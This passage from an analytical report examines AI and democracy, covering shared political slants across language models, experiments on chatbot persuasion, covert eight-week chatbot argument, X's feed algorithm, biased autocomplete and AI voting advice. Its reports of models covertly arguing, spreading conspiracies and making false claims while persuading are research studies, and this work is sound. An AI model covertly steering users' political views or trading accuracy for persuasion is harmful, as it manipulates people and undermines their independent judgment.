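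Nvidia's hold is also loosening as switching to other chips gets easier. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* describes a JPMorgan report in which Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers fell to 39%, from more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. One developer told the bank that moving its models to AMD's chips used to take 6 to 12 months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is one developer's experience, however, and an investment strategist quoted in the Hindustan Times still calls leaving Nvidia slow and costly. Nvidia's share of chips shipped has also stayed at or above 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

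The House chairs warn that removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years. If so, a business can choose a supplier freely but find it hard to leave once it has built its products around that supplier's model. A person who asks an assistant occasional questions can switch in a minute, so ordinary users can probably change suppliers more easily than the businesses and public offices that serve them. The people whom those offices use AI to judge may have no choice of model.

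### Do rival models share the same slants?

Competition protects voters less if every assistant leans the same way, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbot models from various companies, and most of the answers were left of centre. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what models say in real conversations, and companies have since replaced all of those models. Still, the finding shows that different companies can produce similar slants without agreeing to.

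Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Checking one good assistant against another may therefore protect users from fewer errors than the number of brands suggests.

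The most likely cause is that companies train their models on much of the same internet text. Some also copy from one another through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Heffernan cites an estimate that Chinese laboratories offset about half of their disadvantage in computing power this way. A copied model may have the original's slants as well as its skills, and Chinese models also have their own slants on subjects that their government censors.

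An accidental slant like this could narrow the range of views voters see, but it is not domination, because no owner can redirect all the models at will. Prat's measure would not detect that narrowing, because it counts three assistants with different owners as three independent sources even if they give the same answer.

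## Can a conversation with AI change what people believe and how they vote?

If chatbots from rival companies share the same slants, their effect on democracy depends on whether talking to them changes people's minds. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, a chat of about ten minutes often moved opinion more than campaign advertising usually does. But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a political campaign has to find voters who will listen without being paid.

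### The main experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test, a set of three experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

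In conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points. A 200-word message written by the same model moved it by 6.9 points, so about a third of the effect came from having a conversation. The researchers also estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

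People may be easier to move on a policy they have hardly thought about than on a famous politician. Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about politicians in a *Nature* study, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarise in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature's press release, participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is much less than in the policy experiments, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

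The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points before the 2025 elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one person in ten there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of the study, cautioned that such intentions are not actual votes. In Massachusetts, the chatbots had a double-digit effect on support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions of Trump may have been harder to change because Americans had had years to form them, while few people are likely to have had firm views on the measure.

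Newer models are at least as persuasive as earlier ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Advertisements are a low standard of comparison, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants talked by text and did not know whether they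 were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about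 1.7.

### From opinions to actions

Somebody who moves a slider from 40 to 53 has reported a change of opinion but has not acted on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

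The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signatures mostly among people who already had. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to persuade opponents. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers conclude that attitude experiments may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but all eight strategies in the second experiment produced similar numbers of signatures, so a modest correlation between opinion change and signing would have been hard to detect.

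The result was similar for donations. In the study with the debaters, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers who had raised money for it professionally increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is a small commitment, so these results are weaker evidence about decisions that people take more seriously.

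### Why AI persuades

The best explanation for the change in opinions is that AI supplies many factual claims very quickly. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychological techniques, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

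That figure is only a correlation, but the slowed-down AI provides better evidence because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, so the later claims in a long conversation probably add less than the first few.

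Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was the least effective of the eight instructions at getting signatures (16.2 points), and letting it combine all the techniques was the most effective (23.7 points).

Knowing about the listener makes AI messages more persuasive, but by much less than people feared after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models participants' initial opinions and the reasons for them, and gave some models details such as age, gender and party as well. This information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear gain from interaction, which conflicts with the *Science*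 result, but the *Science* experiments were very large and used live conversations with stronger models. If conversational models gain so little from personal data, Cambridge Analytica probably gained little from its voter lists in 2016.

A persuader doesn't need the biggest model either. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. When it was used to choose replies, a small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. So a few companies are unlikely to keep persuasive AI to themselves. That reduces the danger of a monopoly, but it also means a company's safeguards won't stop somebody who uses a different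 model.

### The cost to accuracy

A model that makes many claims tends to get a larger share of them wrong. In the *Science* experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

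In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. In the election study, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they were told to stick to facts. Rand thinks this is because right-leaning content on the internet, which the models learn from, tends to be less accurate.

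People who configure a chatbot can make it strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where they had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading these beliefs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

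These safeguards are welcome, but the companies choose them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a campaign use the same AI, its maker could favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. On Pettit's account of domination, this power would matter even if the maker never used it, unless some law or rival could stop the maker from using it. The open models are one such check, since a campaign that a company refuses to help can use one instead.

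### How much of the effect lasts

The effect of a conversation fades as people forget arguments and hear new ones. One month after the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election study, about a third remained after a month. Rand told the news agency AFP that social scientists seldom find any effect after that long.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

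Persuasion that fades could still affect an election, because a campaign can wait until the last week to use it, as campaigns already do with much of their advertising. People who talk to a chatbot every day might also hear the same argument repeatedly, and nobody in these experiments had talked to one that often.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which AI openly tried to change their minds.

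Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the smaller shift would move someone from the exact middle of the population past just over 1% of other people, and the larger shift would move them past about 14%. On a question with two possible answers, the researchers put the effect at 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

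The most likely reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot argued less than the open one. People use chatbots for tasks like fixing spreadsheets and planning dinners, and most rarely bring up economic policy. When they did, the covert chatbot had to fit its case into an answer to another question, while the open one could spend the whole conversation on it. If persuasion depends on the number of claims a chatbot makes, the covert one was bound to persuade less.

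*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, a chatbot told to argue for one side had a large effect on people's views, while an ordinary informative conversation had no detectable effect. Openness itself probably didn't help, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people change their views less when they know a chatbot means to persuade them. Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks and its effect had little time to fade, while some covert arguments were weeks old.

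Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. That is convincing for the kind of slant they tested. The covert effect looks small even with a cautious margin of error. If we assume three equal groups and don't adjust for people's earlier opinions, it could plausibly be as high as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation, but it could also be zero.

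The study covered only one economic policy, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot slants its answers on everything from crime to candidates. It averaged results over all users, most of whom may have heard few of the arguments, so it can't show how a covertly slanted chatbot affects someone who often asks it about politics. It also lasted only eight weeks, while many people will use an assistant for years.

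### What this could do to an election

To estimate the effect on a whole population, the effect on each person has to be multiplied by the share of people who have such a conversation:

change in average opinion = share reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 5% of people have one open conversation like the one in the eight-week experiment, and the AI pushes them all in the same direction. Opinion would then move by 5% of 21 percentage points, or about 1 point. If a third of the effect lasted until election day, the movement would be about 0.35 points.

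Opposing campaigns would cancel part of this effect. If one side reaches 3% of people and the other reaches 2%, and both are equally persuasive, the net effect is the same as reaching 1%, which moves opinion by 0.21 points at first and 0.07 after fading. That would not change the result of most elections, though 0.07 points would have been several times the margin in Florida in 2000. The calculation also assumes a large effect, because it uses a result about an economic policy rather than a candidate. If AI reached 5% of voters, all in one direction, the 2 to 3 point shift from the American candidate study would move average support by only 0.1 to 0.15 points on the 100-point scale, before any fading.

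Covert argument looks more harmful in the same calculation. About half of American adults use chatbots. If all those chatbots covertly argued for the same policy and moved each user by 1 point, national opinion would move by about half a point. That is more than the open conversations achieved after their effect faded, because the covert effect, though weaker, reaches ten times as many people. Campaigns couldn't do this because they don't control the chatbots. The chatbots' owners could, but no single owner controls them all, and the true covert effect may be zero.

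### Getting people to listen

The sceptics expect AI to fail because it will reach too small a share of people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that the experimental results are real but considers persuasiveness the easy part. A campaign must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and then change a view they already hold, which he thinks is harder still.

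AI seems to make persuasion cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), cited by Simon, estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a million dollars would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That would help any campaign, but the saving is far smaller than the low cost of generating a chatbot's messages would suggest, because AI does little to reduce the cost of finding people who will listen.

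Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the experiments are persuasion in easy mode. Participants have signed up to talk, may not hold their opinions very firmly, and read long paragraphs from a source they trust by default. A real canvasser, by contrast, has to get someone's attention before they close the door.

The researchers who ran the experiments largely agree. Rand said that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues write that conversations like theirs, which had a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

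The sceptics' claim that experiments recruit people who don't care is the weaker part of their case. The AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every group the researchers examined, and 48% of people who had opposed a position at the start supported it after talking to the AI. People who agree to such a conversation can evidently change their minds a good deal. How many would agree without payment is a separate question, on which elections offer some evidence.

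### Deepfakes and adverts in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many people worried more about deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, than about chatbots. The best-known American case came in January, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden won the state's Democratic primary easily, although supporters had to write in his name. Regulators later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

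Most cases were less dramatic. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not intended to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. This suggests that deepfakes had little added effect on those elections.

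Foreign propagandists had little success either. In 2024 OpenAI began publishing reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering, which illustrates how hard it is to get attention. However, OpenAI has an interest in making misuse of its product look harmless, and it could only report the operations it had caught.

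### The 2026 midterms

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using much better models. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to figures Tadepalli collected. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if AI had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

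This rules out a huge effect but not a modest one. If the advertisements had gained Republicans half a point, the polls might have missed by four points instead of four and a half, a difference too small to notice. Detecting it would take something like the study of Fox News, which compared thousands of similar towns with and without the channel. Voters persuaded early would also have appeared in the polls already, so the polling error would not reflect them. And most of the money went on advertisements that people watch, so the result is weak evidence about conversations.

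Text messages are a more direct test of conversation. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange texts with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, opinion among the voters contacted would have shifted by 0.36 points. If only those who stayed for an hour were persuaded, the shift would have been between 0.04 and 0.07 points. Any fading of the effect over time would make both estimates smaller.

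This is the strongest evidence for the bottleneck, although it comes from one campaign's own report. The reply rate might rise as the messages improve, or fall as voters tire of texts from machines. A campaign that mainly wants its own supporters to vote might also do better than one trying to convert opponents, as the petition experiments suggest, because supporters have more reason to reply.

Campaigns don't have to win voters' attention if voters start the conversation themselves. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that some campaigns were already trying, before the midterms, to influence the answers that ordinary chatbots give about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that recruits liberal candidates, said that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over those answers. Haines leads a team that built a system for this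 purpose and may have an interest in overstating that control. The experiments also give no reason to expect large effects from an ordinary factual answer. But a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention, and may know too little about a local race to notice what the answer leaves out.

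## Can feed ranking, default answers and writing suggestions shift opinion unnoticed?

If a chatbot leaves a candidate's tax plan out of its answer, the voter who asked may come away with a different view of the candidate, even though the chatbot made no argument. Other software influences people in much the same way. A social network's feed determines which posts people see, a search engine determines which answer comes first, and a writing assistant suggests words as they type. Users have less reason to be on guard because none of this gives them an argument to dispute.

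Newspaper editors have always chosen which stories to run and which to put at the top, but every reader gets the same front page, so rivals can criticise it. A feed is different for each user, and outsiders can hardly tell which views it favours without running an experiment.

### The experiment on X

The best such experiment took place in 2023 on X, formerly Twitter, which offered users two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In "For you", the default, an algorithm chose and ordered posts from those accounts and others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

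Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens both when people start using the algorithm and when they stop.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
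| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all four outcomes, but switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. People did not change their party or come to dislike the other party more in either case.

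The switch-on results are imprecise because they come from only about 1,200 of the 4,965 participants. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. That is a third of the effect of the single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' eight-week study, and more than three times the effect of their covert chatbot, though the questions were different. Most of the movement came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

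Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share of conservative posts from 15% to 17%. Even so, liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds.

The conservative tilt of X's algorithm may be unintended. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in the period studied happened to be conservative content. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. If Quattrociocchi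 is right, the tilt is a structural risk, because the pressure to hold attention would produce a political effect that no one chose.

### Why switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm showed them. Someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing a post in "For you" will still find the activist's posts after switching to "Following". The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off it. Participants who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed such accounts, and switching it off did not undo those follows.

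The switch-off comparison had about three times as many participants as the switch-on one, so a small sample can't explain its lack of effect. Its margin of error rules out a reversal of even a quarter of the switch-on effect. Experiments in which people left Facebook, and so also lost the accounts they followed, fit the explanation too. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

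The explanation could still be wrong, because people who chose a chronological feed differed from those who accepted the default. They were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but an unmeasured trait, such as a strong wish for control, could lead people both to avoid the algorithm and to react more strongly to it. Assigning newcomers to one feed or the other from their first day on X would show whether the explanation holds.

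### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the main evidence came from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users of both networks from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the networks. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. But their polarisation, other key attitudes and political knowledge did not change significantly.

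Meta's involvement is not a good reason to dismiss this research. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the company could reject a proposed study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor the findings.

The results may differ because people use X more for politics, or because the Meta study took place during a presidential campaign, when people hear about politics everywhere. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that briefly changing one source, while all the others stay the same, often has no measurable effect. Both factors may matter, but neither can explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects within the X experiment, where everyone used the same network in the same summer. The direction of the switch can explain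 both this and the Meta result, because Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that. The Meta result is therefore good evidence that removing an algorithm has little effect within three months, but weak evidence that the algorithm never had one. Nobody has yet tested what happens when Facebook users get the algorithm for the first time.

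Both experiments have limits. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the election period, so the comparison group did not get the usual algorithm. On X, 85% of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed, but the researchers mostly had to trust them. X may also have changed its algorithm since 2023.

Neither experiment can detect effects that ranking has on everyone at once. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more of them, and users of both feeds then see them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the Meta experiment. It also applies to the X experiment, so both may have underestimated the effect of ranking.

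Ranking can also change how people feel about the other party if someone designs it to. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile and antidemocratic posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people and move them up or down. Ten days of this during the 2024 campaign changed participants' feelings towards their opponents. X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on such feelings a year earlier. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, and X's owner could do the same to every user.

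### How slanted are AI answers?

Unlike a feed, which arranges other people's posts, a chatbot writes the answer itself. Rozado's questionnaires suggested that older models leaned left. People seldom give a chatbot a questionnaire, so Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary requests in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, such as one for a short blog post about an aviation tax. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, and collected 148,302 responses from six models.

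None of the six models clearly preferred a party. The Social Democrats were closest to all of them, but the differences between parties were too small to distinguish from chance. The slant depended on the issue and the task. ChatGPT wrote neutral text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, although their makers are American, Chinese and French. Four of the models date from 2026 and two from 2025, so these results are far better evidence about recent AI than the questionnaires are.

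The direction of the slant also varies by country. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) cite earlier studies in which models leaned left on American politics, showed a mixed pattern in South Korea and mentioned radical-right politicians too often in answers about European elections.

### Asking AI how to vote

The slant is much easier to see when people ask which party to vote for. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent five models 36,300 requests from invented voters in the week before Japan's February 2026 election. Each voter stated their sex, region and usually an opinion on one issue, and asked the model to choose among 11 parties.

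Voters' opinions affected the advice far more than anything else. Those who opposed amending the constitution were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to be advised to vote for the Communist Party, depending on the model. The Communists do oppose an amendment, but so do two other left-wing parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, which the models mostly did not recommend. The models showed no general bias to the left. When voters gave no opinion, three of the models most often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, and the other two usually declined to answer.

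Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources that the models can read. Major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software from their websites, while the Communist Party's site, including its newspaper, is open to everyone. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the Grok models cited newspapers more than any other kind of source and still favoured the Communists most strongly on the constitution. In March 2026 the researchers tested four of the most capable models. With web search, a left-wing opinion raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 39 to 60 points. Without it, the effect hardly changed in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so those models had probably learned the association in training. The companies have since released newer models, and each test in March used only 100 voter profiles.

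AI voting advice can favor one party and still help many voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared Gemini's recommendations for Germany's 2025 election with voters' own choices. Following Gemini would have given just over half of them a party closer to their views, and just over 12% a worse match. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for a simple formula that matched people to parties on the issues. Voters would find a slant like this hard to notice, because they see only their own recommendation, which may suit them well.

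The problem predates chatbots. Many Europeans use websites that match them to parties through a questionnaire. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes how small choices about questions and weights can substantially change the recommendations of one such Swiss site. Studies of AI advice seldom measure votes. Miyazaki and Hall cite an experiment in which chatbot advice informed young voters without a party but rarely swayed them.

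### Writing web pages for chatbots

Political parties have a reason to tailor what they publish to the AI models that voters consult. In the Japanese data, Zhang and Xiao found that 25% to 44% of the models' citations went to parties' and similar organisations' own pages. The comparable figure for Google results about the 2024 American election was 5%, although the countries and questions differ.

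To find out how much a party could gain, the researchers had AI rewrite one web page in the party's favour and checked whether the answers changed. The most effective kind of rewriting, which improved the page's organisation, raised a leading Japanese party's chance of appearing in an answer by about 4 percentage points from 72%, and a minor party's by the same amount from 29%. The chance that a minor party got more space than any other party rose from 2.3% to 3.5%.

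These gains are far smaller than the "immense" control Jordan Haines attributed to candidates. A party could rewrite hundreds of pages instead of one, and so could its rivals. Zhang and Xiao counted both flattering and unflattering mentions, used small, mostly older models, and did not test effects on voters.

### Words offered while people write

In experiments, biased writing suggestions have shifted opinion more than X's feed did. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by the information scientist Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias.

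*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, the people who received suggestions held opinions nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. This is equivalent to about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effect of an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

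Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the act of writing seems to matter. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or change it to match. The opinions of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, but these people chose to refuse them and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Few people noticed the bias in the suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others just afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect.

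The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. The researchers instructed the models to be biased, so the results show what a slanted assistant could do but aren't evidence that real assistants are slanted. They also measured opinions right after the writing task, and much of the effect may have faded within weeks. People write far more emails about meetings than essays about the death penalty, so a slanted assistant would have few chances to influence their politics.

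### Does AI make people write and think alike?

An assistant with no political slant could still narrow public debate by giving everyone similar phrases and ideas. In a 2024 experiment by the economists Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as better on average, but those stories were more like one another than the others were.

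Experts quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* warn that language models are making people's thinking more similar as well as their wording. This is plausible, but much harder to establish, because two people can mean different things by the same phrase, and similar stories don't necessarily reflect similar political opinions. There is better evidence that the models themselves are similar, both from the Swedish writing tasks and from the five Japanese voting advisers that kept choosing the same party when three fitted.

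### Why small pushes in one direction can matter

Rival campaigns cancel much of each other's influence because they push in opposite directions. A widely used system may push everyone the same way. Suppose that *n* equally popular systems each move their users' opinions by *d* points, and that chance decides the direction of each push. The typical movement in the whole population is then:

net movement ≈ d/√n

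With 16 such systems and a push of 2 points each, opinion typically moves by about half a point. It moves by the full 2 points if everyone uses the same system or if all 16 lean the same way.

Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that changing an election's outcome might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. His arithmetic is right for a very close race, since 20,000 people switching sides would overturn a lead of nearly 40,000 votes. But this applies only if people who change a survey answer also change their vote. The X experiment gives reason to doubt that, because it shifted views of the Trump investigations but not party loyalty.

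About 21% of American adults use X. If its algorithm had moved all of them by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations, national opinion would have moved by about 1.2 points. This estimate is high because it applies to all users a result found among active users who had avoided the algorithm. It is still large enough to take seriously, and opposing campaigns would not automatically cancel it.

Nobody has measured an equivalent effect for chatbots. The Swedish results suggest that recent models have no consistent party slant in everyday writing, in which case their small influences would partly cancel out. The voting advice is more worrying, because models from rival companies made the same lopsided recommendation. But few people currently rely on chatbots for political news.

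### Readers who choose, doubt and compare

Sceptics reply that people choose their sources, distrust some of them and compare them with one another. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* describes a voter who suspected that a chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear. He told it to answer as a neutral third party, then went to hear the party leaders speak in the street before deciding. The Democrats on X hardly changed their views, though the algorithm showed them more conservative posts than the chronological feed did.

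This reply is strongest for beliefs that people already hold firmly, and it probably explains why no feed experiment has turned Democrats into Republicans. It is weaker where people don't notice the influence. Readers can discount a newspaper they know is conservative, but most participants in the writing experiments thought the biased assistant was fair, and telling them it was biased did not reduce its influence. Comparing sources works only if the other sources lean differently and people still see them. X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half.

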